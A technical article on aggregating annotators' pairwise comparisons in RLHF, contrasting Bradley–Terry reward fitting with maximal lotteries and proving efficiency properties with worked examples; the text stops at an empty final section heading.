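# Pareto efficiency of maximal lotteries and axiom failures of Bradley–Terry reward aggregation

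## How annotators' comparisons become a reward or a lottery

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model, after it has learned to predict text, to give responses that people prefer. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a training procedure combines many of these judgments into a single objective for the model. Annotators disagree partly through carelessness and partly because they want different things, such as a blunt answer or a cautious one. The procedure has to settle these conflicts to produce one objective, so it is in effect a voting rule.

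Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. One of its most basic tests is unanimity, which requires that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the outcome should not favour the one they all rank lower. The usual method of RLHF, which fits a Bradley–Terry reward to annotators' comparisons, can fail this test under some conditions. The maximal lottery, an older idea from voting theory, is another way to combine the same comparisons.

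### The two stages of RLHF

The first stage produces a reward model, a function r that assigns a number to each response. Engineers often build it by replacing the last layer of a pretrained language model with a new one trained to output a score. The labels cover only a tiny part of what a language model could write, so the reward model has to generalise to responses that nobody has compared.

In the second stage a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that the responses it generates earn high rewards. The literature calls the language model in this role a policy: for each prompt it is a probability distribution π over responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard objective, which for a fixed prompt is to choose π so as to maximise

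E[r(y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀), with y drawn from π.

Here π₀ is the model before this stage, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. If training could set every probability freely, the best policy would be

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)).

The constant β sets how strongly the policy favors responses with higher rewards. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up about 1.1 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 50. When β is large, a small error in the reward can therefore cause a large error in the policy.

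### What the Bradley–Terry fit assumes

Reward models usually rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, and that also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. It sets the probability that response x beats response y at

P(x beats y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of one unit gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of two gives it an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

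Write n(x, y) for the number of annotators who prefer x to y. The likelihood of the whole set of labels is the product of σ(r(x) − r(y)) raised to the power n(x, y), over all ordered pairs. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the logistic loss that training minimises:

Σ n(x, y) · log(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

A label adds almost nothing to the loss when its winner already has a much higher reward than its loser. When the loser has the higher reward, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap. If a pair is fitted in isolation and annotators split 70–30, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(7/3), about 0.85. If they are unanimous, the loss has no minimum, because widening the gap always lowers it. In a larger data set, the other comparisons limit the gap, which can lead to violations of unanimity.

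The Bradley–Terry formula can be explained by assuming that every response has a true quality on one shared scale, that each annotator perceives this quality with some random error, and that the response perceived as better wins. Under this assumption, disagreement between annotators is noise. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) objects that this fits problems with a common ground truth, whereas people who judge a language model can differ because they hold different values. The likelihood depends only on the counts of wins, which can be the same in both cases. For example, seventy annotators who always prefer x and thirty who always prefer y produce the same counts, on average, as a hundred annotators who each choose x with probability 0.7.

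The assumption also restricts which patterns of preference the fit can reproduce. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that A beats C equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, consider three players: A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, but the first two figures would force the third to be about 57%, so no set of rewards matches all three. The model cannot reproduce cycles at all. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that models of this type impose a transitivity that real feedback may lack.

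Maximum likelihood still returns a reward when the assumption is false. That reward is then a compromise between conflicting judgments, and it makes sense to ask which compromise. (If every response can receive its own reward, the answer is the Borda order, the ranking by average win share.)

### Margins and maximal lotteries

Fix one prompt and a finite set of responses, and suppose that each annotator ranks all of them without ties. The collection of these rankings is the profile. Real data sets are much sparser than this, but the complete profile is the clean case in which to compare methods. The win share P(x, y) is the fraction of annotators who prefer x to y. The margin is

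M(x, y) = P(x, y) − P(y, x).

The margin runs from −1 to 1. The margins form the margin matrix M, which has one row and one column per response, with M(y, x) = −M(x, y) and zeros on the diagonal. Some papers use differences in head counts instead, which multiplies every entry by the number of annotators but doesn't affect anything below.

A response whose margin against every other response is positive is a Condorcet winner. There may be none. Majorities can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x even though each annotator's own ranking is perfectly consistent, and then any single choice loses a majority vote to something. The way out is to choose a lottery, that is, a probability distribution over responses. Draw one response from lottery p and another from lottery q. The expected margin of the first over the second is

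pᵀMq = Σ p(x) M(x, y) q(y).

A maximal lottery is a lottery p for which pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every lottery q. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) describes maximal lotteries as probabilistic Condorcet winners.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which proposed these lotteries as a target for language models, mistakenly prints the definition with a strict inequality. No lottery could satisfy it, because q may equal p, and pᵀMp is always zero, since each margin cancels the margin for the same pair in reverse order. The proof in the paper's appendix uses the correct weak inequality.

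Game theory shows that a maximal lottery always exists. Suppose two players each name a response, x for the first and y for the second, and the first wins the margin M(x, y) from the second. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that this zero-sum game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a mixed strategy that secures at least v on average whatever the second does, and the second has one that limits the first to at most v on average. Swapping the players turns v into −v, but the game is symmetric, so the swap cannot change the value and v must be zero. A mixed strategy that secures at least zero on average against every opponent is exactly a maximal lottery.

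Finding one is a routine computation. Since pᵀMq is a weighted average over the responses in q, it is enough to check p against each single response y. The task is to find probabilities p(x) that are non-negative, add up to 1, and satisfy

Σ p(x) M(x, y) ≥ 0 for each response y, summing over x.

These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find a maximal lottery in time polynomial in the number of responses. Brandl and colleagues note that the maximal lottery is unique whenever the number of annotators is odd, and in almost all other cases too. The exceptions involve exact ties. If annotators split evenly between two responses, every lottery over the pair is maximal.

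With two responses and a 51–49 split, the maximal lottery gives the majority's choice probability 1, so it is not a form of proportional representation. A strict Condorcet winner also gets probability 1, however narrow its victories. Randomness arises when majority preferences form a cycle or tie.

### The same equilibrium in Nash learning

A language model has far too many possible responses to list in a linear program. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, arrived at a trainable version from another direction. They drop the reward and learn a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They then look for the policy with the best worst case:

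max over π, min over π′, of P(π beats π′).

This is a game whose payoffs are win probabilities. Its solution is the maximal lottery, and the reason takes one line. Without ties, P(x, y) = ½ + ½ M(x, y), with ½ for a response against itself. Averaging over two lotteries gives

P(p beats q) = ½ + ½ pᵀMq.

Halving every payoff and adding a constant does not change which strategies are best, so the two games have the same equilibria. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the general case, in which annotators may be indifferent and each indifference counts as half a win. Ordinary labels already count indifference this way, on average, if indifferent annotators pick at random. They might instead favour whichever response appears first, so the order needs to be random.

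The identity holds for the exact, unpenalised game, but in practice Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty of strength τ that keeps both players near a reference policy. The penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies with the quantal response equilibrium of economics, where players favour better options but sometimes choose worse ones. This equilibrium need not be the maximal lottery, because it gives some probability to everything the reference policy could produce. Munos and colleagues prove that their algorithm, Nash-MD, approaches this equilibrium. After T steps the remaining KL distance is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), provided training can set each probability separately. The bound gets worse as τ shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest when the equilibrium is close to the maximal lottery.

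### Two definitions of respecting unanimity

A pair of responses is unanimous if every annotator ranks the two in the same order. The margin is then 1 in favor of the preferred response, which Pareto-dominates the other.

A reward and a lottery are different kinds of object, and the requirement takes a different form for each. Ge and colleagues define Pareto optimality (PO) for rankings: if every annotator ranks x above y, the output must rank x above y. A reward satisfies PO when it gives the preferred response of every unanimous pair the higher score. A lottery does not rank anything, so the matching condition is ex post efficiency: no Pareto-dominated response has positive probability. (SD-efficiency is a stronger condition, which compares whole lotteries with one another.)

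PO covers every unanimous pair, including pairs of poor responses that a trained model would hardly ever produce, while ex post efficiency applies only to responses the policy can produce. If a reward satisfies PO, its top-scoring response is undominated, so a policy that always returns that response is ex post efficient. A policy trained on the same reward with a KL penalty is not, because by the formula for π* it gives positive probability to every response that π₀ could produce, including dominated ones.

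Full unanimity is probably rare among large groups of annotators. Halpern and colleagues grant this but defend the test, arguing that failing it means ignoring the strongest consensus the data could contain. Every standard voting rule passes the test.

### A worked example

Three annotators rank four responses, best first:

- first annotator: a, d, b, c
- second annotator: b, c, a, d
- third annotator: c, a, d, b

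All three put a above d, and no other pair is unanimous. Each entry below is the margin of the row's response over the column's, and the last column counts how many of its nine head-to-head votes the row's response wins.

| | a | b | c | d | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1 | 6 |
| b | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 4 |
| c | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5 |
| d | −1 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 3 |

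Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, so there is no Condorcet winner. The lottery that gives probability 1/3 each to a, b and c, and zero to the dominated response d, is maximal because its average margin against every response is at least zero. Since b loses to a by 1/3 and c beats a by 1/3, the average margin against a is zero, and the margins cancel in the same way against b and c. Against d, the average is (1 − 1/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/3. With three annotators, this is the only maximal lottery.

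This is not automatic, because d beats b in a majority vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that a language model would do well enough if its outputs stayed inside the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every outsider by majority. Here the Smith set contains all four responses, so that standard would permit d.

When we fit a Bradley–Terry reward with a separate number for each response, the loss is smallest at roughly 0.53 for a, 0.17 for c, −0.17 for b and −0.53 for d. This order follows the win totals and puts a above d, so PO holds. But the fitted probability that a beats d is only 74%, even though a won all three votes against d, because the other comparisons narrow the gap between their rewards.

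The two methods agree on the one unanimous pair but on little else. With a negligible KL penalty, a policy trained on this reward would always return a, even though two of the three annotators prefer c to a, while the maximal lottery randomizes among a, b and c. With a stronger penalty (β = 1, and four responses that were equally likely at the start), the policy returns a about 39% of the time and d about 14%, so it is not ex post efficient even though the reward satisfies PO.

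Munos and colleagues give an example in which the two outputs react differently to small changes in the population. Three types of people, in nearly equal numbers, produce a cycle among three responses. When one type is slightly rarer than the others, maximising the reward selects only the first response; when that type becomes slightly more common, maximising the reward selects only the second. The equilibrium gives each response a probability close to one third throughout. Unanimity can be used to test whether a method ever ranks d above a or ever returns d, and under what conditions the two methods stop agreeing about this, but it does not determine whether a fixed answer or a varying one serves a user better.

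### Kinds of evidence

Ge and colleagues construct an example with six responses in which a Bradley–Terry reward, computed as a weighted sum of each response's features, ranks one response above another that every annotator prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that this cannot happen with three responses whose feature vectors do not lie on one line, provided the comparison data are complete and the best fit is finite. Neither result shows how often such reversals would occur in ordinary use.

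Simulations can measure how often this happens. Researchers draw artificial annotators and responses at random, fit the reward and count the reversed pairs, but the count depends on how they draw them. Data from real annotators avoid that problem, but preference data sets normally contain scattered comparisons rather than full rankings, so "every annotator" may mean only the two or three who saw the pair. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) uses both kinds of data to compare a new fitting algorithm with a linear Bradley–Terry reward, and reports fewer violations for the new algorithm.

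Training runs are the evidence closest to practice, because their results reflect the combined effects of the optimiser, the penalty and finite data on a language model's behaviour, but they are also the narrowest. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to name one of three colours. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text, with another language model as judge, and they caution that their experiments do not establish that one method is superior.

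## Proof that maximal lotteries are Pareto efficient

In the worked example with three annotators, the maximal lottery gave no probability to the dominated response d. For every profile, a maximal lottery never returns a Pareto-dominated response. Not every randomised rule guarantees this. Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer (2015), in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, mention a rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise picks uniformly among all alternatives. The worked example has no Condorcet winner, so this rule would return d a quarter of the time.

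Maximal lotteries also satisfy two conditions that are stricter than ex post efficiency and compare whole lotteries with one another.

### Three degrees of efficiency

Suppose four annotators rank four responses, best first:

- first annotator: c, a, d, b
- second annotator: c, b, d, a
- third annotator: d, a, c, b
- fourth annotator: d, b, c, a

No response Pareto-dominates another here, so every lottery over the four responses is ex post efficient. Even so, all four annotators would be better off with a coin toss between c and d than with one between a and b. Each annotator ranks c and d first and third, in one order or the other, and a and b second and fourth. The toss between c and d therefore gives each annotator an even chance of their first or third choice, while the toss between a and b gives them an even chance of their second or fourth. The first toss is better for them however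 much or little they care about each step down their ranking.

Stochastic dominance (SD) makes this comparison precise. Suppose an annotator ranks the m responses from 1 (best) to m (worst), and let p and q be two lotteries. Let D_k be the probability that q returns one of the annotator's top k responses, minus the probability that p does. Then q stochastically dominates p for this annotator if no D_k is negative, and the dominance is strict if at least one D_k is also positive. In the example, let p be the coin toss between a and b, and q the coin toss between c and d. Then D₁, D₂ and D₃ are ½, 0 and ½ for every annotator.

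The definition matters because of its link to expected utility. If the annotator attaches utility u_k to the response in place k, switching from p to q changes their expected utility by

Σ (u_k − u_{k+1}) · D_k, summing over k from 1 to m − 1.

The utility gaps in this sum are all positive because the annotator prefers each response to the next. If no D_k is negative, p cannot be better than q for any utilities that fit the ranking. If some D_k is negative, p is better than q when the corresponding gap is large enough. So q dominates p exactly when q is at least as good as p for every utility function that fits the ranking.

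A lottery is SD-efficient if no other lottery weakly dominates it for every annotator and strictly dominates it for at least one. SD-efficiency implies ex post efficiency, because moving probability from a dominated response to the response that dominates it improves the lottery for everyone. The coin toss between a and b shows that the converse is false.

A stricter condition uses pairwise comparison (PC). An annotator PC-prefers lottery q to lottery p if, when one response is drawn independently from each, the response from q is more likely to be the better of the two than the worse. A lottery is PC-efficient if there is no other lottery that every annotator finds at least as good in this sense and some annotator finds strictly better. Pairwise comparison compares every pair of lotteries, including the many pairs that stochastic dominance leaves incomparable, so a lottery can fail PC-efficiency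 in more ways.

The policy that always returns a is SD-efficient but not PC-efficient. A lottery that SD-dominated it could use only c and a because of the first annotator, and only d and a because of the third, so it would have to return a every time. Under PC, however, the coin toss between c and d beats it. The first and third annotators rank a second, and the coin toss is as likely to give them something better as something worse. The other two rank a last, so the coin toss always gives them something better.

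Maximal lotteries avoid both kinds of waste in this example. Annotators split evenly between c and d, and each beats both a and b by three votes to one, a margin of ½. Any mixture of c and d therefore has a margin of at least zero against every response. A lottery that gives a and b a combined probability s has a margin of −s/2 against c, so it is maximal only if s is zero. The maximal lotteries are therefore exactly the mixtures of c and d, including c alone and d alone.

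The example also shows that a mixture of efficient lotteries can be inefficient. Always returning a is SD-efficient, and so is always returning b, but the even mixture of the two is not. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015) show in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions* that mixing PC-efficient lotteries can likewise produce a lottery that is not PC-efficient. Two training runs could therefore each produce an efficient policy, and choosing between them at random could still be inefficient.

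### The proof

The proof shows that if q dominates p for every annotator, and strictly for at least one, then q beats p on expected margin, so p cannot be maximal.

Suppose for now that one annotator's ranking has no ties. Let p_k and q_k be the probabilities that the two lotteries give to the response in place k, and let P_k and Q_k be the total probabilities they give to the top k responses, so D_k = Q_k − P_k.

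Suppose the draw from p is the response in place k. The draw from q beats it with probability Q_{k−1} and loses to it with probability 1 − Q_k. Averaging over the draw from p, the chance that q's draw beats p's, minus the chance of the reverse, is

N(q, p) = Σ p_k · (Q_{k−1} + Q_k − 1).

Now replace q by p itself. Two independent draws from the same lottery are equally likely to beat each other, so

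0 = Σ p_k · (P_{k−1} + P_k − 1).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

N(q, p) = Σ p_k · (D_{k−1} + D_k).

Both D₀ and D_m are zero, because every lottery gives probability 0 to the top zero responses and probability 1 to all m of them. Each remaining D_k appears twice in the sum, once multiplied by p_k and once by p_{k+1}. Collecting these terms gives the identity on which the proof rests:

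N(q, p) = Σ D_k · (p_k + p_{k+1}), summing over k from 1 to m − 1.

If q dominates p for this annotator, no D_k is negative, so N(q, p) is not negative either.

When the dominance is strict, N(q, p) must be positive, but this takes one more step, since a positive D_k might be multiplied by zero. Start from any positive D_k and move down the ranking. The run of positive values has to end somewhere, because D_m is zero. Let k be the last place in the run, so that D_k is positive and D_{k+1} is zero. Going from place k to place k + 1 changes the difference by q_{k+1} − p_{k+1}. It follows that

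p_{k+1} = q_{k+1} + D_k,

which is positive. The term D_k · (p_k + p_{k+1}) is then positive too, and no other term can cancel it.

By the definition of the margin, the average of N(q, p) over annotators is the expected margin qᵀMp. If q dominates p for every annotator, and strictly for at least one, then every term in this average is at least zero and at least one is positive. So qᵀMp > 0, which means pᵀMq < 0. But a maximal lottery p satisfies pᵀMq ≥ 0 for every q. Therefore no lottery dominates a maximal one, and every maximal lottery is SD-efficient.

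We can check the identity on the coin tosses in the example. The first annotator ranks c, a, d, b, so the lottery p gives probability ½ each to the second and fourth places, and the identity gives ½ · ½ + 0 + ½ · ½ = ½. A direct count gives the same result, since the draw from q wins with probability ¾ and loses with probability ¼. The result is the same for the other annotators, and ½ is also the margin of c and d over a and b.

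The last step of the argument needs only that N(q, p) is at least zero for everyone and positive for someone, which is the definition of PC-dominance. So the argument also proves that maximal lotteries are PC-efficient. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, explain this in terms of sampling. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery is more likely than not to please a randomly chosen annotator, but a lottery that PC-dominated it would be. The paper credits Fishburn (1984) with the result that stochastic dominance implies preference by pairwise comparison, which the identity above proves.

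### Ties

The same calculation works when an annotator is indifferent between some responses. Responses the annotator considers equally good share one place in the ranking, and p_k is the probability of drawing a response in place k. Two draws from the same place count as neither a win nor a loss, so the annotator adds zero to the margin between them.

There can be several maximal lotteries, as in the example with c and d. The proof covers all of them, since the only property of p it uses is pᵀMq ≥ 0. A linear programming solver may return c, d or any mixture of the two, and all of these are efficient.

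Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013), in *On the Tradeoff between Economic Efficiency and Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, had already proved SD-efficiency with indifferent annotators allowed, but only for strict maximal lotteries, which have a positive margin over every response to which they give zero probability. In the example, a strict maximal lottery must give some probability to both c and d, because c alone only ties with d. Brandl (2014), in *An Application of Fixed-point Theory to Probabilistic Social Choice*, uses a fact that extends the result to all maximal lotteries: if a lottery is SD-efficient, so is any lottery over some or all of the same responses.

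Indifference does cause trouble for a popular alternative. Random dictatorship picks an annotator at random and returns that person's favourite response. When annotators have several favourites, the usual extension is random serial dictatorship, in which annotators take turns, in random order, to narrow the list to the responses they like best among those left. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give a profile where this goes wrong:

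- first annotator: a and c tied, then b, then d
- second annotator: b and d tied, then a, then c
- third annotator: a, d, b, c
- fourth annotator: b, c, a, d

Random serial dictatorship returns a and b with probability 5/12 each and c and d with probability 1/12 each. All four annotators would prefer an even chance of a or b, whatever their utilities. The maximal lotteries for this profile are exactly the mixtures of a and b, so they never return c or d.

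Even without ties, random dictatorship is SD-efficient but not PC-efficient. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, three of five annotators rank a, b, c, one ranks b, a, c, and one ranks c, a, b. Random dictatorship returns a with probability 3/5. Under pairwise comparison, the first three annotators would prefer getting a every time, and the other two would be indifferent. The maximal lottery returns a every time because a is the Condorcet winner.

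### Comparing lotteries that nobody chooses

The margin matrix M also defines a collective preference between any two lotteries, with the group preferring q to p if qᵀMp is positive. Brandl and Brandt (2017) prove in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* that this preference respects unanimity. If every annotator finds q at least as good as p by pairwise comparison, and at least one finds it strictly better, then the group strictly prefers q.

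They illustrate this with 100 delegates who choose among four budget proposals, A to D. Fifty-five delegates rank C between A and D, so in pairwise comparison they are indifferent between C and an even mixture of A and D. The other 45 rank C first and so prefer it to the mixture, and therefore the group does too.

Arrow's impossibility theorem says that, with three or more alternatives, any method of turning individual rankings into a collective one must give up unanimity, let unrelated alternatives influence the result, or follow a single dictator. Brandl and Brandt avoid this conclusion by comparing lotteries and allowing the collective preference to contain cycles. They assume that preferences over lotteries are continuous, behave sensibly when lotteries are mixed, and satisfy a mild symmetry condition. Under these assumptions, the comparison by margins is the only one that treats all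 annotators alike, respects unanimity and ignores unrelated alternatives. The maximal lotteries are the best elements under this comparison.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite this result as a reason to use maximal lotteries for language models. But the unanimity condition in their appendix is too weak for the theorem. It requires only that the group find p at least as good as q when every individual does, so a rule that is indifferent between all lotteries would satisfy it. The theorem also requires the group to strictly prefer p when every individual finds p at least as good as q and at least one strictly prefers it.

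### Pairs on which almost everyone agrees

Lederer (2025), in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, proposes a test that a rule passes if it chooses a response with probability 1 whenever all but k annotators rank it first. Maximal lotteries pass when k is less than half the number of annotators, because a response that more than half rank first is a Condorcet winner, and maximal lotteries choose a Condorcet winner with probability 1.

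A similar tolerance applies to pairs of responses. Suppose that a share η of annotators prefer d to a and everyone else prefers a to d. If a maximal lottery p gives any probability to d, then

p(a) + p(d) ≤ 2η.

The proof compares the lottery's expected margin over d with its expected margin over a. An annotator who prefers a to d cannot also prefer a third response to a while ranking it below d, so this annotator contributes at least as much to the margin over d as to the margin over a. When the lottery draws a or d, the contribution to the margin over d is larger by exactly 1. A dissenter's contribution to the margin over d can be smaller than their contribution to the margin over a, by 1 for those two draws and by at most 2 for any other. In total, the margin over d exceeds the margin over a by at least p(a) + p(d) − 2η. A maximal lottery has an expected margin of exactly zero over every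 response it returns with positive probability, and at least zero over the rest. If it returns d with positive probability, the excess cannot be positive, so p(a) + p(d) ≤ 2η. When η = 0, this contradicts the assumption that d has positive probability, which gives a short separate proof of ex post efficiency.

The bound is the best possible. Take 200 annotators, of whom 99 rank a, d, b, another 99 rank b, a, d, and two rank d, b, a. Then 99% prefer a to d. The majorities form a cycle in which a beats d by a margin of 0.98, while d beats b and b beats a by only 0.01 each. The maximal lottery returns b with probability 0.98 and a and d with probability 0.01 each. Two dissenters are therefore enough to give d, the nearly dominated response, some probability, but only 1%. Surprisingly, a gets no more probability than d, because the lottery includes a only to balance the other two responses.

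### What rankings leave out

SD-efficiency rules out a lottery only when another lottery is better for every utility function that is consistent with the rankings. Under the annotators' actual utilities, a maximal lottery can still be worse for everyone than an alternative that we would have no reason to choose from the rankings alone.

Suppose three annotators rank four responses as follows:

- first annotator: a, b, d, c
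- second annotator: b, c, d, a
- third annotator: c, a, d, b

Each of the three annotators values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.9, their third at 0.8 and their last at 0. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and all three beat d by two votes to one. The only maximal lottery returns a, b and c with probability ⅓ each. It gives every annotator their first, second and last choices equally often, for an expected utility of (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3, or about 0.63. Always returning d, everyone's third choice, would give each annotator 0.8.

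This does not contradict the proof, because d does not stochastically dominate the lottery. Choosing d removes the one-in-three chance of each annotator's worst response, but it also removes any chance of their two best. If the utilities were 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the lottery would give every annotator an expected utility of 0.4, and d would give them 0.1. The rankings are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only rankings has to return the same result.

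A method could avoid this failure by always returning a, since the first annotator prefers no other response to it. But the second annotator would then always get their worst response. Any method that treats the three annotators alike returns a, b and c equally often, and in at least one of the two cases some alternative is better for everyone.

The formula for N(q, p) in the proof has the same form as the formula for a change in expected utility, with p_k + p_{k+1} in place of the utility gap between places k and k + 1. These sums are therefore the utility gaps implied by the lottery. In this example, the implied gaps from first place to last are ⅔, ⅓ and ⅓, while the annotators' true gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Aziz and colleagues (2015) state the general principle, which extends earlier results by Andrew McLennan and Gabriel Carroll: a lottery is SD-efficient exactly when it maximises a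 weighted sum of expected utilities for some utilities that fit the rankings, but these need not be the annotators' real utilities.

Bradley–Terry does not solve the problem. With a separate reward for each response, the fit gives a, b and c equal rewards and d a reward lower by log 2, or about 0.69. The fit uses the same comparisons as the maximal lottery, and these record only which response is better, so neither method can measure how much worse the last choice is.

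Even rough information about strength of preference can help. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt describe an unpleasant task that Alice, Bob or nobody could do. Suppose that Alice and Bob each most want the other to do it and least want to do it themselves. They then disagree about every pair of options, so every lottery is maximal, including a coin toss over who does the task. If we also know that both care much more about avoiding the task than about whether the other person or nobody does it, then leaving it undone is better for both than the coin toss.

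### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the margins are exact and come from one population, that the set of responses is finite, and that the lottery is an exact equilibrium. Real training data and policies violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

The margins must come from complete rankings by a single group of people, because the proof averages each annotator's preferences over every pair. If different people judge different pairs, the result can fail even when every label is honest. In the earlier worked example, suppose the second annotator, who ranks b, c, a, d, labels the pair a and b, and the first, who ranks a, d, b, c, labels all the other pairs. Then a beats d, d beats b and b beats a, each by a margin of 1, while c loses to all three. The maximal lottery for these labels selects d a third of the time, although all three annotators prefer a to d. The margins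 can be distorted in the same way when certain kinds of annotators judge some pairs more often than others. A trained preference model adds its own errors, and its predictions may not match the margins of any group of annotators.

Annotators must also report their rankings sincerely, since the lottery is efficient only with respect to the rankings they report. Brandt and colleagues give an example with five annotators, in which two rank a, b, c, two rank b, c, a, and one ranks c, a, b. The maximal lottery returns a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. If an annotator whose true ranking is b, c, a reports c, a, b instead, the probability of c rises to 3/5 and that of a, this annotator's last choice, falls to 1/5. They also prove that, for four or more alternatives and almost any number of voters, no rule that treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike can be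 both PC-efficient and immune to such misreporting.

A maximal lottery always exists when the set of responses is finite. If every annotator preferred the longer of any two responses and length had no limit, no maximal lottery would exist, because any lottery would lose almost every time to some sufficiently long response. A cap on length makes a language model's set of responses finite, so a maximal lottery exists. However, its efficiency is guaranteed only among the responses in the game. If the margins cover eight sampled responses, the lottery is efficient among those eight, but annotators might unanimously prefer a ninth that nobody sampled.

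An approximate equilibrium gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose a policy's worst expected margin against any opponent is −ε, and it returns a dominated response with probability δ. Moving all of that probability to the dominating response produces an opponent that beats the policy by at least δ², so δ is at most √ε. For example, a policy that loses to its strongest opponent by a margin of 0.01, winning 49.5% of comparisons, could return a given dominated response at most 10% of the time. The KL penalty in Nash learning is one reason ε may be nonzero.

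## Bradley–Terry with a separate reward for each response: when unanimity is respected

If every response has its own reward and the same annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit satisfies Pareto optimality. That is, whenever all annotators prefer one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. Reward models in practice share parameters between responses, which can break this guarantee even with such comparisons. The proof starts from an equation that the best-fitting rewards must satisfy.

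### Observed wins equal predicted wins

As before, n(x, y) is the number of labels that prefer x to y. Let k(x, y) = n(x, y) + n(y, x) be the total number of labels for the pair. As r(x) rises, each win of x over y lowers the logistic loss at the rate 1 − σ(r(x) − r(y)), and each defeat raises it at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)). At the minimum these effects cancel:

Σ n(x, y) · (1 − σ(r(x) − r(y))) = Σ n(y, x) · σ(r(x) − r(y)), summing over the rivals y of x.

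Collecting the terms in σ gives the first-order condition:

Σ n(x, y) = Σ k(x, y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The left side is the number of comparisons x won, and the right side is the number the fitted model predicts. So the fit matches each response's win total, but it need not match its record against any particular rival. In the first worked example, a won six of its nine comparisons, and the fitted rewards also predict six. But they predict 2.2 wins over d, which a beat all three times, and 1.8 wins over c, which a beat only once.

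Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry later found it independently. All three assumed that the Bradley–Terry model was true, but the equation holds at any finite optimum even if the model is false.

### Equal counts give the Borda order

Suppose that n annotators each compare every pair once, and let W(x) be the win total of x. Divide the first-order condition by n and add ½ to both sides. Since σ(0) = ½, the extra term on the right is the predicted win share of x against itself, and the equation becomes

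W(x)/n + ½ = Σ σ(r(x) − r(z)), summing over all responses z, including x.

The right side is now the same function for every response, f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z)), evaluated at t = r(x). Since f is strictly increasing, a response with more wins must have a higher reward, so the rewards follow the Borda order.

Pareto optimality follows from the win counts. In one annotator's ranking, a response wins once against each response below it. An annotator who ranks a above b gives a at least one more win than b, because a beats b and everything that b beats. If all n annotators rank a above b, W(a) is at least W(b) + n, and a gets the higher reward.

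The same equation also limits how small the gap can be. Between r(b) and r(a), f must rise by at least 1. The slope of σ is never more than ¼, so with m responses the slope of f is never more than m/4, and

r(a) − r(b) ≥ 4/m.

In the worked example this bound is 1, and the fitted gap between a and d is 1.06. With many responses, the guaranteed gap is very small. For example, suppose there are 100 responses and every annotator places a and b in the middle of the ranking, with a directly above b. Half the annotators rank the other 98 in some order, and the other half rank them in reverse. The fitted gap between a and b is then about 0.04, so the model predicts that a beats b only 51% of the time, although every annotator prefers a. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy would return a only 4% more often than b, whereas the maximal lottery would never return b.

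A gap this small is also hard to estimate. If annotators and pairs are chosen at random, the standard error falls to half the gap only after roughly 20,000 comparisons per response.

The guarantee weakens quickly when some annotators disagree. A single dissenter who ranks b first and a last gives b m − 1 more wins than a, which can cancel the lead a gets from m − 1 annotators who rank it just above b. If a share η of annotators dissents, the fit is guaranteed to rank a above b only when η is below 1/m. So with more than 100 responses, the fit can rank b above a even when 99% of annotators prefer a. The corresponding bound for maximal lotteries, p(a) + p(d) ≤ 2η, does not depend on the number of responses.

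### When the best fit is infinite

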